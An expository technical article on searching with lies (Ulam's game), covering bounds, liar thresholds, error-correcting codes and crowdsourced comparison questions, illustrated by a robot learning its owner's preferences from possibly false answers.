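Andrzej Pelc solved the one-lie game for every n in 1987. If n is even, the questioner needs the smallest q that satisfies the volume bound, n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q. If n is odd, the condition becomes n(q + 1) + (q − 1) ≤ 2^q. The extra term arises because the first question cannot split an odd number of candidates evenly. With five goals and five questions, for example, the starting volume is 5 × 6 = 30, which is below 32. But the best first question splits the goals three and two. If the answer points to the three, the state is (3, 2) with four questions left. Its volume is 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, which is above 16, so the questioner needs a sixth question.

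In Ulam's problem, the questioner must find a number between one and one million when at most one answer is a lie. Berlekamp's bound shows that 24 questions are not enough, and strategies known before Pelc's theorem needed 26. Pelc's theorem shows that the minimum is 25, five more than with a truthful answerer.

Joel Spencer solved the game for any fixed number of lies in 1992, apart from small cases. Doerr and colleagues state his theorem as saying that the questioner can handle up to 2^q / V(q,k) candidates, multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as q grows. The volume bound is therefore nearly exact when k is fixed and q is large. Cicalese and Rossi add that, for each k, some strategy meets the bound exactly when n is a power of 2, with finitely many exceptions.

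Spencer's strategy relies on the candidates that one more contradiction would eliminate. Osthus and Watkinson call these *pennies*, because each adds exactly 1 to the volume. The questioner splits every other group of candidates as evenly as possible and then uses pennies to make up the difference between the two sides. This can fail if there are too few pennies, which is why small games have exceptions.

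A formula from Rivest and colleagues makes the cost of lies easier to see. With logarithms to base 2, the number of questions is

log n + k·log log n + O(k·log k),

where the last term grows no faster than a constant times k·log k. To see where it comes from, note that V(q,k) is roughly q^k divided by a number that depends only on k. The volume bound then requires q to be about log n + k·log q, and when n is large, q is close enough to log n to replace it inside the logarithm.

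Each lie thus adds about log log n questions, which is 3.3 for the robot's 1,024 goals, 4.3 for a million goals and 6.6 for the 100 either-or preferences. Repetition adds 2·log n questions for each lie, or 200 in the last case. The small overhead can be interpreted as the questions needed to identify the lies, since by the end the questioner has usually learned which answers were lies as well as what the goal is. Identifying one lie among q answers takes log q bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit.

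The formula is less informative when k is large. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, proved that the algorithm by Rivest and colleagues needs at most a constant times (log n + k) questions. If k is about as large as log n, this is a better guarantee than the formula, in which the number of questions added per lie keeps rising. None of these results covers the case where the number of lies grows indefinitely with the number of questions, and the results are quite different when lies are a fixed share of the answers.

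The volume also applies to goals that vary continuously, such as how much an owner values speed relative to quiet. For these, the questioner can only narrow the goal down to a region. Rivest and colleagues prove that q questions can shrink the region to a fraction V(q,k)/2^q of its original size, and that no strategy can guarantee a smaller fraction. Twenty truthful answers reduce the region to about a millionth of its size. If two of the twenty may be lies, the region is only guaranteed to shrink to about one part in 5,000, and reaching a millionth takes 29 questions. The best strategy always picks a question that divides the volume exactly in half, which is possible here because no single candidate is large enough to prevent an even split. Ren and colleagues later used Berlekamp's volume to choose preference queries in an algorithm called ANOLE.

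### When some goals are more likely than others

A robot's maker may know from earlier customers that certain goals are common. The questioner can then aim for a low average number of questions instead of a low maximum. If every answer is true, the best average is within one question of the entropy H(μ), the average of log(1/μ(x)) over all goals x, where μ(x) is the probability of goal x. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, show that k lies raise this to roughly

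H(μ) + k·H₂(μ),

where H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)). When all n goals are equally likely, these two terms reduce to log n + k·log log n.

Suppose half of all owners have the factory-default goal, and the other 1,023 goals share the remaining half equally. The entropy falls from 10 to 6, and H₂ falls from 3.3 to 1.7. A good guess about the owner therefore reduces the number of questions needed both to find the goal and to protect against lies. The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter in a problem of this size, so these numbers are only a rough indication of the reduction.

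The method detects a lie from the answers that follow it. The goals are ordered along a line, and the questioner repeatedly asks which half of the remaining stretch contains the target. If the target is on the left and the adversary answers "right", every later truthful answer is "left", because the target lies to the left of the remaining stretch. In a search without lies, a run of r such answers has a probability of 1 in 2^r. The questioner therefore treats an answer as suspect if the next several answers all point the other way, and asks that question again. The run has to be about log d answers long for the question at step d, so each lie wastes about that many questions.

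An advantage of this method is that the number of extra questions depends mainly on how many lies the adversary actually tells. A questioner who prepares for ten lies but meets an honest labeler asks only a small constant number of extra questions per anticipated lie, instead of the full log log n. The method also tolerates a wrong estimate of the probabilities. If the maker believes that 50% of owners want the default and the true figure is 10%, the search takes about half a question more on average, plus a term that grows with k. In general, the main increase is the KL divergence between the true and the assumed probabilities. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) builds the same overhead into a penalty for programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence.

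### Restricted lies

Sometimes only one kind of answer can be false, and researchers call these false answers *half-lies*. For example, if the robot records "no" whenever its owner fails to respond in time, a "no" may be wrong, but a "yes" is always right. Another example is a medical test that gives false positives but never false negatives.

Dumitriu and Spencer report that, for fixed k and many questions, the questioner can handle 2^k times as many candidates if the lies are half-lies, meaning that every "yes" is true and only a "no" can be false. Roughly half of the answers are "no", so a single lie can occur in half as many places, and the number of possible arrangements of k lies falls by a factor of about 2^k. Since each additional question doubles the number of candidates, this saves only about one question per lie. The terms log n and k·log log n in the formula by Rivest and colleagues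 stay the same.

The gain is even smaller when labelers have three possible answers, as in the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, where a contractor could also call two clips equal. There are six ways to replace one of three answers with another. If a labeler may confuse a preference with a tie but never reverses a preference, four remain. By Dumitriu and Spencer's general formula, this restriction multiplies the number of candidates by 1.5^k, which saves about a third of a question per lie. The formula depends only on how many confusions are possible, not on which ones, and Dumitriu and Spencer say they have no elementary explanation for this.

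Knowing that the lies occur close together helps more. Doerr and colleagues study lies that all fall within k consecutive questions, as they might if a labeler lost concentration for a while. The questioner then needs roughly log n + log log n + k questions, so each further lie adds about one question instead of log log n. For the robot, 17 questions are enough when up to three lies fall within three consecutive questions, compared with 21 when they can fall anywhere. With up to five lies, 20 questions are enough when the lies fall within five consecutive questions, and at least 27 are needed when they can fall anywhere.

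### Error-correcting codes

Berlekamp studied how to send a message over a line that flips some of the bits, when the sender can see which bits arrived. Doerr and colleagues explain why this is the same problem as questioning someone who may lie. The sender and the receiver agree on a questioning strategy in advance. Each bit the sender transmits is the true answer to the current question about the message, and a flipped bit is a lie. The receiver sends back every bit as it arrived, so both sides always know which question comes next. A strategy that finds one of n candidates in q questions despite up to k lies is therefore also a code that sends one of n messages in q bits and corrects up to k errors, using feedback. Rivest and colleagues trace the equivalence in part to an unpublished paper called "The Mathematics of Watergate".

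If the questioner must choose all the questions in advance, the problem is equivalent to designing an ordinary error-correcting code, in which the sender gets no feedback. Whitty's *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula* gives the example of the Hamming code, which identifies one of 16 candidates from seven questions even if one answer is a lie.

Suppose the 16 candidates are combinations of four either-or preferences, a, b, c and d, each equal to 0 or 1. The first four questions ask for a, b, c and d. The other three are checks:

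- Question 5: Is a + b + d odd?
- Question 6: Is a + c + d odd?
- Question 7: Is b + c + d odd?

The questioner compares the last three answers with what the first four imply. A lie about a causes mismatches on questions 5 and 6, a lie about b on 5 and 7, a lie about c on 6 and 7, and a lie about d on all three. If only one of the last three answers mismatches, that answer is the lie. Each possible lie produces a different pattern of mismatches, so the questioner can identify and reverse it.

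The starting volume is 16 × (1 + 7) = 128, which is exactly 2⁷, so every possible record of seven answers matches one goal with at most one lie. If the adversary breaks the limit and lies twice, the record therefore matches a different goal with one lie, and the questioner chooses the wrong goal without any warning.

The same construction works for the robot's 1,024 goals, where ten preference questions and four checks, all fixed in advance, are enough. The four checks can agree or disagree in 16 patterns, and the questioner needs only 15, one for no lie and one for a lie in each of the 14 answers. With 1,024 goals and at most one lie, choosing each question based on earlier answers does not reduce the number of questions needed.

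Feedback makes the general problem much easier to analyze. Dumitriu and Spencer write that the number of candidates a batch can distinguish appears difficult to determine even approximately, and that it was unknown for a single half-lie. Dagan and colleagues describe a simple packing argument showing that a batch needs at most about 2k·log log n extra questions, twice as many as the adaptive strategy uses. Good codes, such as the Hamming code, can use fewer.

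A batch also needs questions that are harder to answer. In the adaptive strategy, the robot can look for a lie by asking about preferences the owner understands, but the batch version asks whether an odd number of statements about the owner are true. The owner has to decide on each preference and then combine them correctly, so one uncertain preference can make several answers wrong.

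## What share of false answers can a questioner survive?

When an adversary may falsify a fixed share of the answers, asking more questions also allows more lies, and above a certain share no number of questions is enough. That limit is only about 5% for a robot that repeats its ten questions equally often. Well-chosen subset questions raise it to between a quarter and a half, depending on the rules.

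### The three thresholds

In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) worked out the limit for three versions of the game. In each, the questioner asks q subset questions and must then name the goal with certainty. The adversary may falsify a share r of the answers, rounded down to a whole number.

In the batch game, the adversary sees all the questions before answering any. In the adaptive game, only the total number of lies counts. The *prefix-bounded* game is also adaptive, but the share of lies can never exceed r at any point, so at most ri of the first i answers can be lies. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives the full result, including what happens exactly at each threshold.

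| Game | Threshold | Questions needed below it | Exactly at it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1/4 | A multiple of log n | The questioner needs a multiple of n | The adversary wins if n is large enough |
| Adaptive | 1/3 | A multiple of log n | The adversary wins if n is 5 or more | The adversary wins if n is 5 or more |
| Prefix-bounded | 1/2 | A multiple of log n | The adversary wins if n is 3 or more | The adversary wins if n is 3 or more |

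The multiples depend on r and grow as r approaches the threshold.

### Batch questioning: one quarter

When questions are asked in a batch, each possible goal implies a set of true answers. Suppose two goals imply different answers to 40 of 100 questions. The adversary can answer 20 of those 40 to match one goal and 20 to match the other. Either goal could then be the true one, with 20 of the answers being lies. To be sure of finding the true goal, the questioner needs every pair of goals to differ on more than twice as many answers as the adversary can falsify.

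The Plotkin bound, from coding theory, limits how much the records in a large set can all differ from one another. A question that splits n goals evenly separates (n/2)² of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and an uneven split separates fewer. One question therefore separates at most a fraction n/(2(n − 1)) of the pairs, which is barely more than half when n is large. It follows that two records differ, on average, on at most that fraction of the questions, and at least one pair differs on no more than the average. The adversary lies on half of the answers where that pair differs, or at most about a quarter of all the answers.

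When the limit on false answers is exactly one quarter, the questioner can still win but needs many questions. The robot could ask a parity question, like the checks in the Hamming code, about every non-empty group of its ten preferences, for a total of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 questions. Any two goals imply different answers to 512 of them. At most 255 answers can be lies, so the true goal conflicts with at most 255 answers, while any other goal conflicts with at least 257.

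A smaller share of lies requires far fewer questions. If the questioner picks subsets largely at random, the true answers for any two goals differ on about half the questions, which leaves room for some lies. The usual guarantee for such designs, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, is that about log₂ n / (1 − H(2r)) questions are enough, where n is the number of goals, r is the share of lies and H is the binary entropy function. For 1,024 goals, that is about 36 questions at a 10% share of lies and 344 at 20%. *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (Ruzomberka, Jang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the exact minimum for large batches is still an open problem.

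### Adaptive questioning: one third

Berlekamp found the threshold of one third in his 1964 thesis, and the argument needs only three goals, A, B and C. A yes-or-no question can at most separate one goal from the other two, so the adversary can always give an answer that contradicts at most one goal. If the contradictions are spread evenly, each goal is contradicted at most q/3 times after q questions, and all three remain possible if a third of the answers may be false.

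The questioner can try to distribute the contradictions unevenly, for instance by asking only questions that single out B or C. If those two collected q/2 contradictions each, only A would remain possible. The adversary therefore needs a second rule. As soon as two goals have at least q/3 contradictions each, the adversary picks the one that has just reached this limit and makes every later answer consistent with it. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta and Zhang, 2024) includes this rule in its version of the proof.

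Suppose there are 30 questions, so the adversary may tell ten lies. After 24 answers, C has eleven contradictions, B has just reached ten, and A has three. The adversary now switches to giving only answers that fit B, so B stays at ten. The six remaining answers can bring A to nine at most, so A and B both survive. The result is the same whenever the adversary switches. If it switches after T answers, B and C already have at least 2q/3 contradictions between them, so A has at most T − 2q/3. The remaining q − T answers can raise A's count to at most q/3.

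The table lists five goals rather than three because the number of allowed lies is rounded down. With four goals, five questions are enough to handle one lie, and a third of five rounds down to one, so the questioner wins. With five goals, handling one lie takes six questions, but six questions allow two lies.

Dhagat and colleagues have a strategy for when fewer than one third of the answers are false, and it makes that threshold easy to understand. The questioner arranges the goals in a line and narrows the search to a stretch that the answers so far support. It asks whether the goal is in the left half of that stretch and, if the labeler says no, asks about the right half. If the labeler says no again, the two answers together contradict the earlier one that placed the goal in the stretch. At least one of the three is a lie, so the questioner discards all three and goes back a step.

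The adversary must therefore tell at least one lie for every three questions it wastes, so with fewer than q/3 lies it cannot waste all q questions. Each step forward takes at most two questions. Once the stretch has shrunk to a single goal, the questioner keeps asking about that goal until the questions run out. Dhagat and colleagues prove that (2·log n + 1)/(1 − 3r) questions are enough, which is 210 for the robot if 30% of the answers may be lies.

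### A limit at every point: one half

In the 30-question example, ten of the first 24 answers (42%) contradicted B. The adversary could do this because only the total at the end counted. The prefix-bounded rule with the same one-third share would have ruled out B by then.

The prefix-bounded rule stops the adversary from telling all its lies at the start. If the share is 40% and there are 100 questions, an adversary in the ordinary adaptive game can make the first 40 answers false. In the prefix-bounded game, the first two answers must be true, and at most two of the first five can be lies. If the questioner starts by repeating one question, the majority of the answers so far is therefore right at every stage.

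Dhagat and colleagues describe a strategy by Aslam and Dhagat that builds on this. After t answers, the questioner drops every goal that more than rt answers contradict. The questioner picks a question that divides the remaining goals in half and repeats it until one half is gone. Each answer contradicts one of the halves, so when r < 1/2, both cannot stay within the limit for long. The strategy is slow because early lies count toward a limit that keeps growing. When r is 40%, the number of questions grows roughly as n^0.74. Spencer and Winkler's result shows that a multiple of log n is enough.

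If up to half of the answers can be false, an adversary can keep the questioner from ever identifying the goal among three possibilities. The first answer must be true, since half of one rounds down to zero, but the adversary can choose an answer that leaves two goals possible. The adversary then contradicts these two in turn, so neither is ever contradicted by more than half of the answers.

A developer can approximately satisfy the prefix-bounded rule by drawing a worker at random from a large pool for each question. If a fixed fraction of the pool is hostile, lies arrive at a fairly steady rate, although they may still exceed the allowed share in the first few answers.

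### Searching with weights

Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors*, study a game in which the labeler gives more informative replies. The goals are points in a network, and the questioner names one of them. The labeler either confirms it or names a neighboring point that lies on a shortest path to the true goal. If the goals lie on a line, the replies are "lower", "higher" and "that's the one". Rankings can also form such a network, in which neighbors differ by one swap.

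The algorithm gives each goal a weight and keeps count of the replies that contradict it:

1. Start every goal with a weight of 1 and a count of zero.
2. Ask about the weighted median, the point whose total distance to all the goals is smallest when each distance is multiplied by the goal's weight.
3. For every goal that the reply contradicts, add 1 to the count and divide the weight by a constant Γ, which is greater than 1.
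4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one goal has a count within the lie limit.

Suppose the robot's 1,024 goals lie on a line and Γ is 4. The robot asks about goal 512 and hears "higher". Goals 1 to 512 drop to a weight of ¼ each, or 128 in total, while the other 512 goals still total 512. An ordinary binary search would ask about goal 768 next. The weighted median is goal 704, which is closer to the half that the reply counted against, because the reply may have been a lie.

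To bound the number of questions, Dereniowski and colleagues track the total weight. If the reply points to a neighbor, the goals in that direction hold at most half of the weight, since otherwise the median would lie further that way. They keep their weight, and all the others lose a factor of Γ. The total therefore falls to at most

½ + ½·(1/Γ) = (Γ + 1)/(2Γ)

of what it was. The same holds for "that's the one" if the confirmed goal has at most half of the weight.

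If a reply confirms a goal that already has more than half the total weight, the total may hardly fall. The proof pairs each such confirmation with a later reply that points away from the same goal. Together, the two replies contradict every goal at least once, so the total weight falls by a factor of at least Γ, which is more than two ordinary steps would achieve. If too few replies point away from the confirmed goal, it still has the most weight at the end and is the true one.

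After Q questions, the total weight is thus at most n·((Γ + 1)/(2Γ))^Q. The true goal has at most rQ contradictions, so its own weight is at least Γ^(−rQ). Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

Q·log(2Γ/(Γ + 1)) ≤ log n + rQ·log Γ.

The best choice is Γ = (1 − r)/r, which makes 2Γ/(Γ + 1) equal to 2(1 − r). Collecting the terms in Q leaves

Q ≤ log n / (1 + r·log r + (1 − r)·log(1 − r)) = log n / (1 − H(r)).

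For 1,024 goals, this is about 19 questions at a 10% share of lies, 36 at 20%, 84 at 30% and 344 at 40%.

With this Γ, the weights are the likelihoods that a questioner would compute if it assumed independent errors at rate r. The same calculation misled the robot earlier, when three lies about one question gave a false goal a probability of 79%. Here the algorithm uses the weights only to choose the next question. It does not stop until every goal but one has exceeded the lie limit, however improbable the other goals look.

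### Why yes-or-no answers lower the limit

The bound of Dereniowski and colleagues holds for any share below one half, although an adaptive questioner loses at one third. The two results are compatible because the allowed replies differ. If three goals A, B and C are in a row and the questioner asks about B, "lower" fits only A, "that's the one" fits only B, and "higher" fits only C. Every reply contradicts two of the three goals, so the adversary can no longer give a reply that fits two of them. After q questions, any two goals have at least q contradictions between them, so if the share is below one half, at least one of the two must exceed the limit.

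The same paper confirms this for binary replies, where the questioner names two neighboring points and the labeler says which is closer to the goal. If no point has more than Δ neighbors, the method works when the share of false answers is below 1/(Δ + 1). On a line Δ is 2, so the limit is one third again. For searches over the positive integers, the paper's results put the limit at one half with three-way replies and one third with binary ones.

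Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev (2020), in *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback*, give the exact cost of adaptive yes-or-no questions when n is large, which Berlekamp and Zigangirov established. Up to a share of (3 − √5)/4, about 19%, it is again log n / (1 − H(r)). From there to one third it is

log n / (0.694·(1 − 3r)),

where 0.694 is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, 1.618.

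The rubber method reaches this second figure by assigning each goal a string of yeses and noes that never contains two noes in a row. The questioner asks questions whose true answers spell out the correct goal's string. After a false answer, the next two true answers are both "no", and the questioner uses this pair as an eraser to delete the mistake. Each lie therefore uses up three questions, which leaves (1 − 3r)q answers for the string. The golden ratio appears in the figure because the number of strings without two consecutive noes grows by a factor of 1.618 with each added answer, instead of doubling.

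| Share of lies | Batch, yes or no | Adaptive, yes or no | Adaptive, replies that point toward the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 19 | 19 |
| 20% | 344 | 36 | 36 |
| 30% | Impossible | 144 | 84 |
| 40% | Impossible | Impossible | 344 |

These are the formulas' values for 1,024 goals, and they can overstate how many questions a small problem needs. If up to 10% of the answers can be false, 14 yes-or-no subset questions are enough for an adaptive questioner, because a tenth of 14 rounds down to one lie.

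### Random errors at the same rate

If each answer is false independently with probability p, the leading term is still log n / (1 − H(p)). But the questioner must now accept a small probability δ of naming the wrong goal, because chance can always produce more false answers than expected.

Dereniowski and colleagues derive their result for random errors from the adversarial one by planning for a share of false answers slightly above the error probability p. If the owner answers falsely 20% of the time and the robot runs the weighted search for a share of 30%, the robot asks up to 84 questions and can tolerate 25 false answers. The expected number is about 17, and the probability of 26 or more is about 1%.

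A questioner who cares about the average number of questions can do better. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) give a network search for a questioner who knows how likely each goal is. It takes at most (H(μ) + log(1/δ) + 1)/(1 − H(p)) questions on average, where H(μ) is the entropy of the distribution over goals. For 1,024 equally likely goals, an error rate p of 20% and a failure probability δ of 1%, the bound is about 63 questions. They also prove that the number of questions in ordinary binary search with yes-or-no replies has the same leading term for every error rate below one half.

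So requiring yes-or-no answers does not hurt the questioner when errors are random as it does when the labeler chooses them. Asking questions in batches does not hurt much either. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not increase the rate at which a sender can communicate when errors are independent, so choosing each question based on earlier answers does not change the leading term in the number of questions needed.

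At an error rate of 40%, a questioner needs somewhat more than 344 yes-or-no questions if the errors are random. If an adversary chooses the errors, no number of such questions can reliably tell five goals apart. Researchers flagged 39% of HH-RLHF comparisons as probably mislabeled, which is close to this rate, so whether such data can identify a goal depends on what caused the errors.

### Returning a short list

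A questioner may not need to narrow the goals down to one. If two remain and both require the same behavior, the robot can act. If they require different behavior, someone the developers trust can choose between them. Coding theorists call this relaxed task *list decoding*.

Gupta and Zhang prove that an adaptive questioner who may return two goals can survive any share of lies below 3/7, or 43%, but not above it. The questioner uses a strategy that Spencer and Winkler designed for finding a single goal. It ranks the goals by how few answers contradict them, then asks whether the true goal has an odd-numbered place in the ranking. Each answer therefore contradicts either the first-ranked goal or the second.

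To defeat a list of two goals, the adversary starts with seven and must keep three of them possible. One of the two answers to any question contradicts at most three of the seven, so by giving that answer the adversary adds at most 3/7 of a contradiction per goal on average. Once one goal has so few contradictions that it is sure to remain possible, the adversary stops protecting it. It then uses the three-goal strategy on the three goals with the next-fewest contradictions, which keeps two more possible.

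The same reasoning shows that a questioner who returns ℓ goals cannot survive a share above

1/2 − 1/(2^(ℓ+2) − 2),

which is 1/3 for one goal, 3/7 for two and 7/15 (46.7%) for three. Spencer and Winkler's strategy falls slightly short for lists of three, because an adversary can defeat it with 31/67 of the answers (46.3%). Gupta and Zhang leave open whether another strategy reaches 7/15.

When the questions are asked in a batch, allowing a list of two goals does not raise the limit. If three goals have records that look random relative to one another, each disagrees with the other two on about a quarter of the questions. An adversary who always gives the majority answer therefore keeps all three possible while falsifying only about a quarter of the answers. Longer lists help, but the gap between the limit and one half shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the list length. For adaptive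 questioning, Gupta and Zhang conjecture that the gap shrinks exponentially.

### Adapting only a few times

A developer who sends comparisons to a labeling company can hardly revise the next question after every answer. According to *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022), for any share of false answers below one third, a fixed number of batches is enough, however many goals there are, and the total number of questions rises only by a constant factor.

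The number of batches must increase as the share of false answers approaches one third. If the first batch is short, the adversary can falsify all of it with few false answers. If it is long, falsifying about a quarter of it leaves three goals possible, and falsifying a third of the remaining answers then keeps two of them possible. Either way, the adversary needs to falsify less than a third of all the answers.

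Gupta and colleagues also measure how much feedback the sender needs in the coding version of the problem. A multiple of log log n bits is enough to tolerate a share of false answers close to one third. Exceeding one quarter takes at least that order of feedback, so the limit stays at one quarter when the number of feedback bits is fixed. But Ruzomberka and colleagues found that, for shares up to about 8%, a fixed number of feedback bits can bring the number of answers needed as close as one likes to log n / (1 − H(r)), which even feedback after every answer could not improve on.

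Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback*, combine occasional feedback with lists. Their method extends a scheme for random errors that resembles asking the robot's ten questions and then looking for the lie. The sender transmits the message as it is, then a compressed description of which bits arrived wrong, then a description of the errors in that description, and so on. With a share r of errors, each description is about H(r) times as long as the transmission it describes. The total length is

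log n·(1 + H(r) + H(r)² + …) = log n / (1 − H(r)).

Joshi and colleagues prove that an adversary cannot increase the total length by spreading the errors unevenly over the stages. For yes-or-no answers, the method works with shares of false answers close to one half, well past the one-third threshold, and the size of the final list does not depend on n. The list is certain to contain the true message if feedback follows every bit, but has a very small chance of missing it if feedback is only occasional. However, the guaranteed limit on the list's size grows so fast as the total length approaches the ideal that, for a problem with only 1,024 goals, the list could include all of them.

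## What is lost when people can only answer comparisons?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the questioner can ask about any set of goals. Labelers usually choose between two options, and these comparisons can divide the goals in far fewer ways. This restriction does little harm if the questioner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, but it can remove almost all of the protection against lies if the questioner asks all the questions at once.

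### Parity questions

The Hamming code and its relatives rely on *parity questions*, which ask whether an odd number of statements are true. For example, a robot might ask its owner, "Is exactly one of these true: you prefer quiet to speed, you prefer mornings to evenings?" An owner who prefers quiet and mornings has to answer "no" because both statements are true. An owner who prefers speed and evenings has to give the same answer, so the answer on its own reveals neither preference.

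Mistakes also accumulate. If the owner misjudges each statement independently with probability ε, the answer to a parity question about d statements is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^d) / 2.

When ε is 10%, that is 18% for two statements, 24% for three and 37% for six. The robot's 14-question batch has four checks, which cover an average of at least six preferences each.

In *Reasoning from connectives and relations between entities*, Mackiewicz and Johnson-Laird (2011) gave 32 students statements such as "Ann is taller than Beth or else Beth is taller than Cath", meaning that exactly one of the two comparisons is true. The students drew fewer valid conclusions from these than from statements with "if and only if". Mackiewicz and Johnson-Laird suggest that "or else" makes people keep two separate possibilities in mind, and that people tend to overlook what is false in each. A questioner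 asking about two comparisons could use the easier "if and only if" wording, because it is the same parity question with "yes" and "no" swapped, but there is no equally natural wording for six.

Studies of how people learn to sort objects provide similar evidence. According to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, people learn rules about one feature more easily than parity rules about two, and usually find parity rules about three the hardest of all. But learning a rule is a different task from answering a question about one's own preferences.

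Kim and Chung (2020), in *Binary Classification with XOR Queries*, had 400 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sort 600 pictures of cats and dogs. Some questions showed one picture. Others, called parity questions, showed four and asked whether an odd number of them contained a cat. Given the workers' error rates, the theoretical minimum was 2,300 parity questions or 5,200 single-picture questions. In practice, parity questions did better than two of the three methods for combining single-picture answers, and about as well as the third. Kim and Chung suggest that 600 pictures may be too few for the theoretical advantage to appear. *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021) still calls it an open question whether complex questions save money in practice.

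Cats and dogs are also easy to tell apart. If all the workers were equally reliable, the two minimums would correspond to error rates of about 2% on one picture and 9% on four. Under Kim and Chung's formula for random errors, parity questions about four items need 62% fewer answers than single-item questions when people misjudge 2% of items, but 14% more when they misjudge 10%. Preferences are probably harder to judge. When labelers compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. If they had the same true preferences and made independent mistakes, each would have been wrong about 17% of the time. At that rate, even parity questions about two items need about 23% more answers than single-item questions.

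*Semisupervised Clustering by Queries and Locally Encodable Source Coding* (Mazumdar and Pal, 2019) compared two kinds of question about the same 1,000 pairs of films. Each film was either an action film or a romance. Ten volunteers gave 234 wrong answers to the parity question, "Are these the same genre?", and 105 to "Are both of these action films?" A volunteer who recognizes one film as a romance can answer the second question without knowing the other film.

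Some researchers have tried to keep the advantages of codes while making the questions easier. *Coding for Crowdsourced Classification with XOR Queries* (Pang, Mahdavifar and Pradhan, 2019) limits the number of items in each parity question because workers can handle only a few. If every answer is correct, its method can come close to the minimum number of questions while keeping the size of each question fixed as the problem grows. The paper also allows for missing answers, but leaves wrong answers to future work. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) uses codes to design yes-or-no questions that are easy for workers to answer. Its results, partly from Mechanical Turk data, suggest that a good code can do better than majority voting.

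### One preference at a time

Dhagat and colleagues worked out how much protection remains when the questioner may ask only simple questions. A *bit question* asks about one binary digit of the goal, which for the robot is one of its owner's ten preferences. If the questioner must ask all the bit questions in one batch, no method does better than repeating each one, because the adversary can split 2k answers about one preference evenly and leave both possibilities open.

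An adaptive questioner can stop asking about a preference as soon as one answer has come up k + 1 times, since those answers cannot all be lies. Every answer on the losing side is then a lie, and there are at most k of these in total. With M preferences, the questioner therefore needs at most

(k + 1)M + k

questions, which Dhagat and colleagues prove is the minimum. For the robot, this is 21 questions with one lie and 43 with three, compared with 30 and 70 in a batch.

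Adapting helps much less when the adversary may falsify a fixed share of the answers. If the share is 10% and the robot asks Q questions about its ten preferences, it must ask about each one more than Q/10 times, because otherwise the adversary could falsify every answer about one of them. That adds up to more than Q questions, so no number is enough. The robot can tolerate a share of at most about 9%, up from 5% when it asks its questions in a batch, and this limit falls as the number of preferences grows.

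Questions that join preferences with "and" remove this obstacle. If the robot lists its goals in binary order, goals that agree on the first few preferences are consecutive. It can then ask, "Do you want me to be quiet, work in the mornings and stay out of the bedroom?" The strategy described earlier, which wastes three questions for each lie, needs only such questions. It works for any share of lies below one third and takes 30 questions at 10%. The film experiment suggests that people may find "and" easier than parity, although the questions near the end of this search join all ten preferences.

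### Cuts on a line, asked in one batch

Suppose the robot has to find its owner's ideal speed among 1,024 settings, and the owner likes a speed less the further it is from the ideal. If the owner prefers setting 399 to setting 400, the ideal must be below 400. The comparison is therefore a *cut question*: "Is the ideal below this point?"

If the owner is truthful and the robot can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, it needs ten cuts. If it must choose all its questions in advance, it needs all 1,023, because two neighboring settings imply the same answer to every cut except the one between them. As before, asking each cut 2k + 1 times protects against k lies. For one lie, that takes 3 × 1,023 = 3,069 questions, compared with 14 when the robot can ask about any subset.

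No cleverer batch of cuts exists. With fewer than 3,069 questions, the robot must ask at least one cut no more than twice. Call it "Is the target below c?" The adversary answers as follows:

1. For every cut lower than c, say "no".
2. For every cut higher than c, say "yes".
3. For the cut at c, say "yes" at most once and "no" at most once.

Both c − 1 and c remain possible, since the only lie would be the "no" at c if the target is c − 1, or the "yes" at c if the target is c. The same argument works for k lies, since the adversary can split up to 2k answers about one cut without using more than k lies for either target. The questioner therefore needs exactly (n − 1)(2k + 1) cuts to separate n ordered candidates in a batch.

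When the adversary may falsify 10% of Q answers, the robot must ask each cut more than Q/5 times. It can therefore use at most four cuts, which separate only five candidates, however large Q is. If Q/10 is not a whole number, rounding down the number of false answers allowed can make it possible to separate a sixth candidate, or a seventh with only 19 questions. With subset questions, a batch of about 36 can separate all 1,024 candidates even when 10% of the answers may be false.

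An owner will hardly notice an error of one setting, so exact identification may be too strict a test. With one lie, 100 evenly spaced cuts narrow the ideal speed to about 3% of the range. A 10% share of lies is much more harmful, even by this looser standard. Dividing the range at every (2k + 1)th cut of a batch gives at most five pieces, so at least one piece covers a fifth of the range or more. Only 2k cuts fall inside that piece, so the adversary can answer half of them each way, and the ideal speed could still be at either end.

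### Choosing each cut after the last answer

Using only cuts, an adaptive questioner can tolerate any share of lies below one third, the same limit as for subset questions. Dhagat and colleagues begin with a simpler strategy that works below one quarter. Suppose earlier answers place the ideal speed between 256 and 511, with one answer supporting each end. The robot asks whether the ideal is below 384, and the owner says yes. The robot then rechecks the lower end by asking whether the ideal is below 256. If the owner says no, the two new answers together support the range from 256 to 383. If the owner says yes, that contradicts the earlier answer about the lower end, so the robot discards both new answers and the two that supported the range from 256 to 511, then goes back a step.

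At least one of the four discarded answers is a lie, so each lie wastes at most four questions. The strategy needs at most 2(log n + 1)/(1 − 4r) questions, where r is the share of answers that are lies. If 10% of answers are lies, that is at most 37 questions for 1,024 settings and 70 for about a million.

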